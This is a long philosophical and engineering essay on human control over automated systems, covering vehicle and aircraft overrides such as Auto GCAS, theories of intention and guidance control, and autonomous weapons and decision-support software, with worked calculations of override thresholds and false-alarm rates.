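In one story, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog and doesn't see a wrecked car in her lane. Her car swerves round it. In the other, John comes upon the same wreck and knows he has a duty to stop and help, but tries to drive on because he is tired. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to get out and help.

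The rules treat these cases alike, but only Lucy's car carries out its driver's intention. Lucy is like the unaware pilot, whereas John is informed and his car overrules him. It enforces a legal duty against his wishes, like a court-ordered breath-test lock. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio recognise that John's case is different and say they are not campaigning for cars like his. They add that other rules could give drivers more freedom.

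The ordering also goes wrong for a driver who changes plans. Suppose someone driving home hears that their child is ill and turns off towards the hospital. The turn conflicts with the more remote plan to drive home, so under the first rule the car should ignore it. One could reply that driving home is no longer the plan, or that concern for the child is more remote still. Either reply may be right, but applying the rule would then require knowing which plans the driver still has, and the rules were supposed to help with that.

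Remote reasons are not always better than near ones. Lubitz seems to have planned the Germanwings crash at least some hours ahead, so his plan was more remote than his choice of altitude. Applying the rules to his reasons alone would have helped him. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that both near and remote reasons can be either *motivating* (they move somebody to act) or *normative* (they really count in favour of acting).

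*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons. A system that did so would not have served Lubitz's intention to crash, since there was no good reason to crash. But adopting this standard means giving up the US claim, because a machine that does whatever there is good reason to do may disregard what its user intends.

In practice, reasons don't sort neatly into levels. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) identified thirteen categories of human reasons that should inform a car's manoeuvres. Several could apply to a single manoeuvre, and one category could belong to more than one level. The near-to-remote scale is useful for noticing that a driver has more than one intention, but it can't determine which one the car should serve.

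### Does an earlier intention have any authority?

Suppose a pilot knows all the relevant facts, including where the hill is, and still wants to fly towards it. It is hard to see why an earlier intention should count against what the pilot wants now. The pilot knows everything they knew before take-off and whatever they have learned since. Bratman quotes Donald Davidson, who held that an intention is "like an interim report" on what seems best given what one knows. If the report turns out to be wrong, there is generally no reason to keep following it. Deciding to do something also cannot create a good reason to do it where there was none.

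Bratman accepts much of this. In his view, a prior intention is not a reason for acting in the way that a desire is. It matters because people gain overall from being planners. For example, friends will stop making lunch appointments with someone who cancels at the slightest excuse. He thinks this supports sticking to plans in general, but not to one that is obviously mistaken.

Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* describes a later theory of Bratman's, from 1999, meant to explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan against their present preferences while remaining able to revise it when those preferences change. Roughly, it depends on whether they expect to regret giving up the plan. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman says that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why a plan should bind someone in a particular case.

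The better reply for a defender of overrides is that most commands at the controls are attempts to carry out a plan, and few are informed decisions to abandon one. The objection applies to overriding a pilot who has seen the hill and has a reason to approach it, but not to Auto GCAS rescuing a pilot who hasn't seen it.

Bratman's exception for people with reason to distrust their own judgement extends this reply a little. Pilots learn in training that the inner ear misleads them in cloud. A pilot can therefore want, in advance, a system that will override them even when they feel certain. This case is closer to Ulysses than to the pilot who fails to see a hill, though this pilot foresees a false belief, whereas Ulysses foresaw a dangerous desire.

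The objection does show that an informed person needs some way to stop an override. Bratman considers building an "escape clause" into people's habits, under which they reconsider whenever it is obvious that they should. The paddle switch that cancels an Auto GCAS recovery works this way, but Airbus's hard limits have no equivalent in normal operation.

Bratman also suggests that designers of an artificial planner could omit the clause if stricter rules worked better over the long run. Airbus could make a similar argument for its limits. But Bratman's argument concerns a machine that pursues its designers' goals, whereas an airliner has a pilot who may be able to see when following the rule would be a mistake.

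### Telling a slip from a change of mind

If the machine should follow an informed change of mind but not a slip, it needs a way to tell them apart. A passenger can ask the driver, "Did you mean to turn here?", but a machine usually has to rely on less direct evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests a slip | Suggests a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a clear warning | The person reverses the command | The person acknowledges the warning and carries on |
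| The person's other actions | They still fit the old plan | They prepare for a new one |
| The command itself | It is brief, or too quick to be a decision | It takes a deliberate extra step |
| Awareness of the danger | There is no sign of it | The person has mentioned it or allowed for it |

A person's response to a warning is the best of these kinds of evidence, because the warning supplies a fact the person may have missed. The F-22 pilot descending over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016 pulled up after hearing an alert, which was good evidence that the descent had been a mistake. Continuing after a warning is weaker evidence of a change of mind, because an unconscious pilot would also continue, and a disoriented one may respond by pulling towards the ground.

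Other actions can help show whether a pilot's plan has changed, because a new plan requires different steps. Lubitz selected an altitude below the mountains and kept the captain locked out, which makes sense only as part of a plan to crash. But a confused pilot's actions can also look purposeful. Pulling hard to climb is correct in an upright aircraft, and a pilot who is upside down may do it because he thinks he is upright, so an observer has to consider what the pilot believed.

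The pointing experiment gives some support to the Auto GCAS team's decision to stop letting slight stick movements cancel a recovery. If people's hands can follow a target for a fraction of a second even when they mean to stop, a slight stick movement is poor evidence of what a pilot has decided.

Gathering this evidence takes time. The F-35's system prompts the pilot before it acts, but the F-16's takes over with less than a second to spare, too late to prompt the pilot. Its designers had to judge in advance how likely such a dive was to be unintended. Afterwards, investigators can interview the pilot, as the Defense Department safety office did with the F-22 incidents. The pilot may say they had the ground in sight and were about to pull out, which would mean the command was deliberate and the override unneeded. But a pilot who has nearly flown into the ground may prefer to remember it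 that way.

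## Can a person control a machine that they can no longer steer or stop?

A pilot can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery, but a soldier who changes their mind after launching a homing missile cannot steer or stop it. If controlling a machine means being able to intervene, the soldier has lost control of the missile. Some philosophers reject that definition and argue that people can control a machine through what they understood and decided beforehand, so a weapon could be under human control even when nobody can recall it.

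### Guidance control

The argument starts from a theory of how people control their own actions. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that people are morally responsible for what they do if they have *guidance control* over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out its two conditions:

1. The process that leads to the action responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and do so in a fairly wide range of circumstances.
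2. The process is the person's own. They see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may hold them responsible for the effects.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in trouble in the street and know that they ought to help, but be unable to go outside. They fail the first condition because they can't act on the reason they recognize. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons but fails the second condition, because somebody else implanted the process behind their actions. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin chose that method and is still responsible for the result.

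Neither condition specifies how closely the person must supervise the process while it runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply both to processes that take place partly inside a machine.

### Tracking and tracing

Their version of the first condition, which they call *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have believed it if it were false.

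Suppose an officer uses a sensor system to check whether children are near a target. The system tracks the children's presence if it would report them when they were there and not when they weren't. A weapon connected to those sensors meets the whole condition only if a report of children would also stop the attack when the officer's reasons require that.

A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The A330's stall protection had a similar weakness because it tracked a sensor reading rather than the real angle of attack.

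The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash. The driver is still responsible, because that inability traces back to an earlier decision to drink before driving.

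The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary knowledge, and nobody intends any misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still hold that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

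They also discuss aircraft systems that steer converging planes apart. Pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency, though they can overrule them. A pilot should find out before flying whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later can't override the system is responsible because of that omission. But no pilot can inspect everything, so designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. Boeing failed in that duty to the Lion Air crew, whose manuals didn't describe MCAS.

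Auto GCAS meets both conditions fairly well. It responds to the terrain and, by triggering late, to pilots' wish to fly without interference. The engineers and test pilots who set the trigger knew what the system would do.

### Two reasons why autonomous weapons fail to track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think critics of autonomous weapons are probably right about the robots of 2018, for two reasons. The first is that these weapons can't follow the reasoning of the military personnel behind them, especially the reasoning the law requires. A commander has to consider whether an attack is necessary, whether it distinguishes combatants from civilians, and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

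The second reason is that the weapons can't adjust to everything that matters morally on a battlefield. A weapon would have to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and also ordinary civilians from those who appear to have joined the armed resistance, while the situation around it keeps changing.

Better sensors and software would do more to solve the second problem than the first. They could help a weapon recognize that a man is carrying a rifle, but deciding whether to kill him requires weighing the benefit of his death against the danger to people nearby. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that future weapons might meet their conditions if armies used them only in suitable operations.

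Mark Roorda argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss his proposal, agree that control doesn't have to be close in time or space, but doubt that commanders understand the weapons well enough. A procedure can require assessments that a commander isn't able to make. Before a launch, the commander would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it in time.

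Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war still meets the tracking condition if a commander who knows this uses it for an unlawful attack, because it responds to the commander's reasons. Surprisingly, the same weapon could then meet the condition when used by a ruthless commander but fail it when used by a conscientious one, whose legal reasoning it can't follow. The stricter standard in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* would avoid this result, because the ruthless commander's reasons don't justify the attack.

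### Giving up direct control to gain control

In the 2016 GAEI guest post *Are drones out of control?*, Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues that people normally gain control by delegating it, whether to another person or to a machine. His example is his bicycle, which is locked in the courtyard while he writes. He is neither watching it nor thinking about it, but he has more control over it than if he had to guard it himself, because the lock does a better job and he can get on with his work.

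*Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) supports this by distinguishing control from the activity of controlling. Control is a capacity, and people can have it without doing anything. They can also be busy controlling something without having control of it, like a security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while robbers break in from underneath.

The chapter's main example is a set of office lights that switch on when somebody walks past. The department's members no longer operate the lights, but they still control them if they chose the system at a meeting and could reverse that choice at another. If the university's administrators installed the lights and the department had no influence over the decision, its members would not have control, even if they liked the result.

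Under this test, the Air Force clearly controls Auto GCAS because it can remove the system from its aircraft. Pilots have some control of their own because they can switch it off, but merely being glad to have it would not give them any.

People who delegate a task lose direct, conscious control of it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio identify two situations in which that control is worth keeping. One is when the routine that has taken over may conflict with the person's wider goals, as MCAS did when it pushed the plane's nose down because of false data. The other is when outsiders may take over the routine and use it against the person. In *The Control Paradox* (2020), Di Nucci applies a similar argument to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better, but recent populist revolts suggest that many feel disempowered by the arrangement.

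The bicycle lock is a much easier case than a weapon because its owner can open it at any time, and until then it only has to stay closed. The 2014 chapter argues that a political leader who approves autonomous drones with no shut-down button may be responsible for what they do but no longer controls them, so choosing to use a machine is not always enough to control it. The chapter doesn't fully explain why drones need a button when office lights don't. A likely reason is that a drone can kill somebody long before a government reconsiders its policy, while a department can wait until its next meeting to correct the lights.

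### The thermostat

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further than Di Nucci. He argues that people can have meaningful control of a weapon that they cannot guide or stop after launch (Wood, 2026).

He is responding to campaigners who say a human must control each attack. He calls this standard a ban in disguise, because no weapon that selects its own targets could meet it. It would also rule out missile defences, which have to fire without waiting for a person and which few people object to. Taken literally, it might even rule out older weapons that scatter explosives over an area, since nobody controls where each explosive lands.

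Wood first argues that a person can control a machine that doesn't track their moral reasons. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C), and it turns the heating and cooling on and off to maintain that temperature. Suppose a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous. Wood now has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. If he forgets to change the setting and the colleague falls ill, Wood thinks that he has failed in his duty but that he controlled the thermostat throughout.

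In case the thermostat seems too simple to compare with an autonomous system, Wood imagines a more sophisticated one. It uses sensors and machine learning to work out how warm he feels, so it cools the room when he wears a thick sweater. He can change the settings only in the early morning. He wears the sweater on the day his colleague visits, and the room becomes too cold for the colleague. Wood says he still controls the thermostat, although he can't adjust it during the meeting and may not understand exactly why it has changed the temperature.

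Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat does track a reason, the preference for 72°F that Wood acted on. If a weapon can meet their condition by tracking a ruthless commander's reasons, a thermostat can presumably meet it by tracking those of a forgetful professor. On that reading, the thermostat isn't a counterexample to tracking, but it does show that a machine can be under someone's control without responding to a reason they would have acted on had they remembered it.

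### Setting the rules before launch

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon executes them. He argues that being in the policy loop is what matters for control. The people who deploy a weapon can narrow what it might do in several ways:

| Kind of limit | Wood's example | What it prevents |
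|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The weapon carries a single grenade | Bringing down a multi-storey building |
| Range | It can travel five miles | Attacking a city fifty miles away |
| Time | It deactivates an hour after launch | Attacks later in the day |
| Place | Its users keep it out of farming areas | Mistaking farm machinery for tanks |
| Target type | It rejects anything with a marking on a "no-strike" list | Attacking objects its users know to be protected |

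His central example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this might use it only where there is no construction or farming, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks are in the field but farmers have gone home. The commander could also add a camera and require all sensors to agree before the weapon attacks. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, that requirement could stop the weapon from attacking at all, so the commander might switch off the vibration sensor.

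The commander wants the weapon to follow the rule "destroy the tanks in this area", but it can only follow a rule such as "destroy the loud, heavy objects in this area that have the profile of a tank". Wood's limits deal with this by confining the weapon to a time and place in which the two rules have the same result.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can achieve. Suppose an area contains nine tanks at all times and three bulldozers during the day, and the weapon is equally likely to strike any of them. A daytime strike has a 3 in 12, or 25 per cent, chance of hitting a bulldozer. If somebody leaves one bulldozer running in the area on one night in ten, the chance at night is 0.1 × 1/10, or 1 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from the commander's knowledge of the area, since the weapon recognises tanks no better at night. It disappears if that knowledge is out of date, for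 example if farmers are working through the night during the harvest.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend much the same method for cars, suggesting that planners can give an automated car a separate lane if it can't deal safely with cyclists. They count this as a way of meeting the tracking condition, whereas Wood presents his limits as an alternative to it. The two sides agree more about what armies should do than their disagreement about the thermostat suggests.

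The limits make autonomous weapons less useful militarily. *Meaningful human command*, a 2026 paper with the same title as the earlier proposal for advance control directives, finds it paradoxical to develop autonomous systems and then restrict their capabilities to satisfy a demand for human control. It proposes replacing the idea of meaningful human control with one of command. Wood's argument works best for a weapon that searches a small area for a short time. But armies will often want autonomous weapons to search large areas for long periods where they can't communicate with an operator, and a commander can foresee much less in those conditions.

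### When software recommends the targets

Wood calls a machine *will-extending* if it carries out what its user has decided. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do so. Each vehicle it attacks is a target because the soldier wanted it destroyed. A machine is *will-offloading* if its user also hands over the decision. Wood's main example is decision-support software, which analyses intelligence and recommends targets or courses of action.

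Wood thinks that decision-support software can leave people less control than a weapon that attacks on its own. The usual ranking is the opposite, because the software can't fire anything and a person approves every strike. But the user sees the recommendation before forming a view, and it shapes how they think about everything else. People also tend to trust automated advice too much and to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. If they come to regard the software as a better judge than themselves, they defer to it and become, in Wood's phrase, "meat-robots pressing buttons".

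Wood considers the objection that decision-support software and autonomous weapons involve the same delegation, because a senior officer decides what kinds of target the software should look for, just as a commander does with the weapon. He replies that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement in advance, including which bystanders might be present and what could go wrong, knowing that it can't be corrected later. An analyst who uses decision-support software gets involved only after it has produced an answer.

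The Lavender operators, who often approved a target after about twenty seconds, fit Wood's description. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for defensive systems that must react quickly. The group argues that without a few seconds to think, operators can end up rubber-stamping. That is probably true, but the Lavender operators often took about four times as long, and more time helps only people who use it to form their own judgement.

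Wood is less convincing when he says the two machines differ in kind. He accepts that good design and training can stop decision-support software from having this effect. An analyst could record an assessment before seeing the recommendation. A commander could also launch an autonomous weapon with its factory settings and no thought about bulldozers, or choose grid square D-14 because software recommended it. In the last case, the weapon would extend a decision that the commander had already offloaded to the software. Whether a machine extends or offloads its user's will therefore depends largely on how the person uses it.

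Offloading some work can also improve judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", AI would take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law. The United States made a similar claim in its 2018 paper. But *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a trend in which military AI systems develop from tools for analysis into systems that increasingly direct what people do. Wood's claim that decision-support software may do as much harm as autonomous weapons, or more, is plausible but untested. He cites research on people's general tendency to defer to automation, but no experiment comparing users of such software with commanders who launch autonomous weapons.

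The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) concluded that decision-support systems raise issues that intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons have neglected or barely explored. It recommended that states consider whether these systems need a multilateral process of their own.

### A reckless user who is still in control

Wood separates control of a tool from control of what happens when someone uses it. A person who fires a gun blindly into the air doesn't control where the bullets land, but Wood says this person still has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising it with gross negligence. If control required knowing exactly where a bullet would land, he argues, people would lose control of their weapons whenever the wind blew.

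Suppose three commanders each launch the anti-tank weapon near a construction site. The first finds out when the workers leave and launches it after they have gone. The second knows the weapon may attack a bulldozer but launches it at midday without checking. The third wrongly believes the weapon can tell bulldozers from tanks. By Wood's standard, only the first two control the weapon, because a machine extends a person's will only if they know enough about it to foresee roughly what it will do.

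This is a sensible way to decide whom to blame. The reckless commander shouldn't escape responsibility for a bulldozer driver's death by saying that the weapon was out of control. But the American argument was that people can exercise *judgement* through automation, and the reckless commander made no judgement about the workers' safety for the weapon to carry out.

Wood could answer that the commander judged the risk acceptable. But if launching the weapon is enough to show that, then pressing a button is enough to show that an operator judged a strike acceptable. The US delegation denied this in its example of the operator who presses a button by reflex. A defender of the US position therefore needs a stricter standard of control than Wood's, one that also requires the commander to have considered the particular risks of the attack.

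Control of the tool doesn't guarantee that the weapon carries out the commander's intention either. Suppose the careful commander waits until night and the weapon still destroys a bulldozer, because a driver has come back for it. Wood would say the commander controlled the weapon and had bad luck. US policy would class the strike as an unintended engagement. Both descriptions can be correct, but the US claim is about the outcome, so it depends on whether such weapons hit the wrong target less often than people do.

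### What Wood assumes

Wood assumes that the states and companies that develop and use these weapons are acting in good faith and trying to comply with the law. Otherwise, he says, there is no point in discussing rules, because nobody would follow them. But many rules exist because some people will try to get round them, which is why arms control treaties often provide for inspections. Wood's account of control, however, doesn't depend on good faith, since a commander who deliberately attacks civilians with a well-understood weapon is extending their will as effectively as anybody else. Good faith is necessary for the further conclusion that using such weapons can be permissible.

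The assumption of competence matters more, because Wood's account makes control depend on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's doubts about commanders apply here. The bulldozer weapon has one important weakness that is easy to state, but a commander may have trouble learning all the weaknesses of a recognition system trained on millions of images. Wood accepts that opaque AI may make a weapon less predictable. He denies that this removes control and treats it mainly as a legal problem, since the law forbids weapons whose effects their users can't limit. Yet if users can't foresee roughly what a weapon will attack, they seem to be in the position of the third commander.

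Finally, Wood excludes weapons that learn during use, because they might not keep following the rules that people set before launch. This exclusion fits badly with his second thermostat, which apparently uses machine learning to get better at detecting how warm he feels. If it goes on learning after he has set it, it is the type of system he thinks armies probably shouldn't deploy. He may still control the thermostat, since a mistake about the temperature is usually harmless and he can correct it the next morning, but then the example provides little support for the claim about weapons.

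Philosophers have not yet examined the distinction between will-extending and will-offloading systems in much detail. *Stop Saying “AI”* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper that introduced the distinction, but Wood is the lead author of both. He describes his treatment of it as a brief first look.

### New information after launch

Wood points out that circumstances can change even between firing a bullet and hitting the target. But a bullet's flight lasts about a second, and a weapon might search for an hour. Suppose that ten minutes after launching it, the commander learns that refugees on farm vehicles are entering the area. The commander now wants the attack to stop, but the weapon will keep following the rules set before launch, carrying out an intention the commander has given up.

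A shorter time limit reduces this risk but also gives the weapon less time to find its targets. A working radio link would let the commander call off the attack to protect the refugees. But the enemy might jam the link or use it to take over the weapon, and takeover is one of the dangers that lead Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio to recommend keeping direct control. Without a link, the commander controls the attack only through decisions made before launch, so their control can be no better than their forecast of the next hour.

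## How sure must the machine be before it overrides?

Every override depends on a prediction that the operator's current command will lead to a bad outcome. These predictions are sometimes wrong, so designers have to decide how likely the bad outcome must be before the machine overrides the operator.

### The override threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the machine has measured. Overriding a safe command has a cost *F*, such as a spoiled manoeuvre. Failing to override a dangerous one has a cost *M*, such as a crash. The expected cost of overriding is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of leaving the command alone is pM. Overriding is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

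p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the machine should override when danger is more likely than not. But a crash is much worse than a spoiled manoeuvre. With F = 1 and M = 10,000, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, and the machine should take the controls whenever there is more than about one chance in 10,000 of a crash. That seems to favour almost constant intervention, at least for a fighter pilot flying low through a valley. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next two subsections.)

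The designers of Auto GCAS did nearly the opposite by ranking staying out of the pilot's way above avoiding collisions. The formula is correct, but F = 1 is far too low for the harm of a false override.

### A hundred false overrides for each real danger

Suppose aircraft pass close to terrain 100,000 times, and in one of those passes the pilot is about to hit it. The system overrides the pilot in that pass, but also in 0.1 per cent of the safe ones. That makes about 100 false overrides for one real danger, so only about 1 per cent of overrides respond to a real danger, even though the system correctly leaves the pilot in control in 99.9 per cent of safe passes. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

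This doesn't yet show that the system is bad. A probability of 1 per cent is a hundred times the threshold, and 100 false overrides with a loss of 1 each add up to far less than the loss of 10,000 that the system prevents.

The threshold is higher if false overrides can kill. An unneeded pull-up might stall a slow aircraft or put it in another's path. The false stall recovery on Qantas 72 seriously injured people in an aircraft that was in no danger. If one false override in a hundred caused a fatal crash, the system would kill about as many people as it saved. *F* would then be about a hundredth of *M*, and the threshold would rise to about 1 per cent.

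False overrides also lead annoyed pilots to switch the system off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that nuisance warnings had this effect. Suppose a system catches 99 per cent of dangers when it is on, but interrupts so often that pilots fly with it off 40 per cent of the time. It prevents 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59 per cent, of crashes. A system that intervenes less often and catches only 90 per cent of dangers prevents about 88 per cent of crashes if pilots leave it on 98 per cent of the time. Any estimate of the harm from a false override should therefore include the later rescues it makes less likely.

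The US claim also depends on whose priorities *F* and *M* reflect. If an override is supposed to carry out the pilot's intention, they should reflect what the pilot cares about, and a pilot in combat may consider an interruption much worse than a safety office would. A pilot might still accept a hundred false overrides for one rescue, as people put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they make toast. But even if a pilot agrees to a policy, some overrides under it may not carry out the pilot's intention, as happened on Qantas 72.

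### What waiting reveals

If 1 per cent of pilots in a steep dive were unaware of the ground, a system that took over at the start of every dive would be wrong 99 times out of 100. It could instead wait until a pilot who knew about the ground would normally have pulled up.

Assume that 95 per cent of unaware pilots do nothing by the deadline, while the rest notice in time. Only 0.1 per cent of aware pilots do nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pilot who has done nothing is unaware is

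(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

In 100,000 dives, 950 unaware pilots and 99 aware ones reach the deadline without acting. Waiting until then cuts the number of false overrides from 99,000 to 99. The system doesn't rescue the other 50 unaware pilots because they have already pulled up by themselves.

Almost all of the benefit comes at the end. The middle row of this table is also based on the assumption that 60 per cent of aware pilots have not yet pulled up halfway through the dive.

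| When the system decides | Unaware pilots who have done nothing | Aware pilots who have done nothing | Probability that an inactive pilot is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the dive | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Halfway | 99% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Deadline | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |

Halfway down, inaction is weak evidence because most pilots who know exactly where the ground is haven't acted either.

Warnings benefit much less from this. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones describes the trade-off for collision warnings in cars. An early warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because a sensor was wrong or the hazard has since gone away.

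The calculation depends on how aware pilots behave, which the Auto GCAS team measured when it set the nuisance budget. If 5 per cent of aware pilots pulled up after the deadline, the probability that the pilot is unaware would fall from 91 per cent to 16. During a landing, the probability stays at about 1 per cent however long the system waits, because aware pilots also keep descending to the ground.

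### A ground avoidance system for small aircraft

Small civilian aircraft spend much of their time taking off and landing, particularly when the pilot is a student. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested for the FAA how well a NASA system would suit one such aircraft, the Cessna 172. They measured separately how often it prevented crashes and how often it would have interfered with normal flights.

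The system can escape by climbing straight ahead or while turning left or right. It takes over only when it is about to lose the last escape that would clear the terrain, a rule the researchers call "last man standing". Having three escapes lets it wait longer than it could with one.

To measure protection, the researchers simulated flights over a region of southern California that is flat in the north and mountainous in the south. They randomly varied the aircraft's position, speed, bank and rate of descent, as well as the wind. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground, and a second flew the recovery if the system activated. In 64,493 simulated flights, the system activated 49,804 times and the aircraft still hit the ground in 771 of those cases, a protection rate of 98.45 per cent. Many of the failures occurred in steep mountains at speeds close to a stall, where a light aircraft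 can do little to climb away.

That rate probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers left out any flight in which the system would have activated at the very start, because the aircraft was already in danger. They also tuned the system's predictions to match its recovery autopilot, and a real aircraft may not match those predictions as closely.

To measure nuisance activations, they ran the system on the position reports that aircraft broadcast to air traffic control, after estimating details that the broadcasts leave out, such as bank angle. The data covered 8,241 flight segments, totalling 3,377 hours, flown by Cessna 172s in the Los Angeles area in early 2021. The system would have activated at least once in 34.05 per cent of the segments, although none of these flights ended in a collision. Most activations were near runways, often as a pilot practised landing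 and taking off again without stopping.

The system already addressed this by suppressing activations inside a rectangle drawn around each known runway. In the March data, that reduced the share of flights with an activation from 60 to 34 per cent. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside a rectangle, as the aircraft was lining up to land. The researchers warn that an automatic manoeuvre at that stage could itself endanger the aircraft. Bad altitude data caused a few of the other activations, and the researchers judged several on one training flight to be warranted.

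The system would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* that US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 per cent of these, or about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. Over the same number of hours, the system would activate about 200,000 times, which by this rough calculation is nearly 800,000 activations for each fatal accident prevented.

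So this version would intervene too often even if a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a false override, the standard that seemed to favour constant intervention. By that standard, preventing one crash justifies at most 10,000 false overrides. The calculation applies a national accident rate to flights around a few busy airports, where pilots practise landings repeatedly, so the true number of false overrides per prevented crash could be several times lower. It would have to be about 80 times lower to change the conclusion.

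Better tuning might achieve that. LeClair and colleagues report that an experimental system based on the same NASA software, connected to a commercially available autopilot, caused little nuisance in 53 test flights, including near airports. Those flights lasted only 61.3 hours, but at the rate Hook and colleagues found, the system would have activated more than 120 times. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up some protection to reduce the nuisance. Most of their simulated recoveries cleared the terrain by more than the 50 feet the system allows for, which suggests it could often have activated later.

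### Braking for a driver and blocking a driver

Engineers have long disputed whether a machine should ever take authority without being asked. A common principle is that the human must have the final say. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, challenge this principle with a model of two driving situations. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and the distracted driver does nothing. In the other, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind.

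In the braking case, the computer has to make two judgements, that the situation is unsafe and that the driver isn't responding. It can get either wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that automatic braking prevents the accident is

P(judges unsafe | unsafe) × P(judges inactive | inactive)

The probability that a warning prevents an accident is the probability that automatic braking would prevent it, multiplied by the probability that the driver heeds the warning. If the computer recognises danger 98 per cent of the time and the driver's inaction 99 per cent of the time, automatic braking prevents 97 per cent of accidents. A warning that 80 per cent of drivers heed prevents 78 per cent. Whatever the numbers, a warning can't do better than automatic action, because it also depends on the driver responding.

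False warnings and false braking are equally likely, since both come from the same misjudgement of a safe situation. But a false warning is only irritating, while braking hard for no reason may get the car hit from behind. Automatic braking therefore has a larger *F* in the threshold, so the computer should require stronger evidence of danger before braking than before sounding an alarm. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest delaying the computer's decision until the last possible moment, which helps automatic braking but leaves a warned driver less time.

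A car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake, but it has to infer a coming lane change from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror. The computer can then warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. Stiffening the wheel is *soft protection*, which the driver can overcome with more force, and ignoring the steering is *hard protection*, which the driver can't. They correspond to Boeing's soft limits and Airbus's hard ones.

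Hard protection prevents the most accidents in the model, for the same reason that automatic braking works better than a warning. But if one lane change in 1,000 is unsafe and the computer misjudges 1 per cent of the safe ones, it will block about ten safe lane changes for each unsafe one. Soft protection lets the driver push through when the computer is wrong, but the driver may also push through when it is right.

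Earlier driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues suggest that drivers care about more than avoiding accidents. They readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

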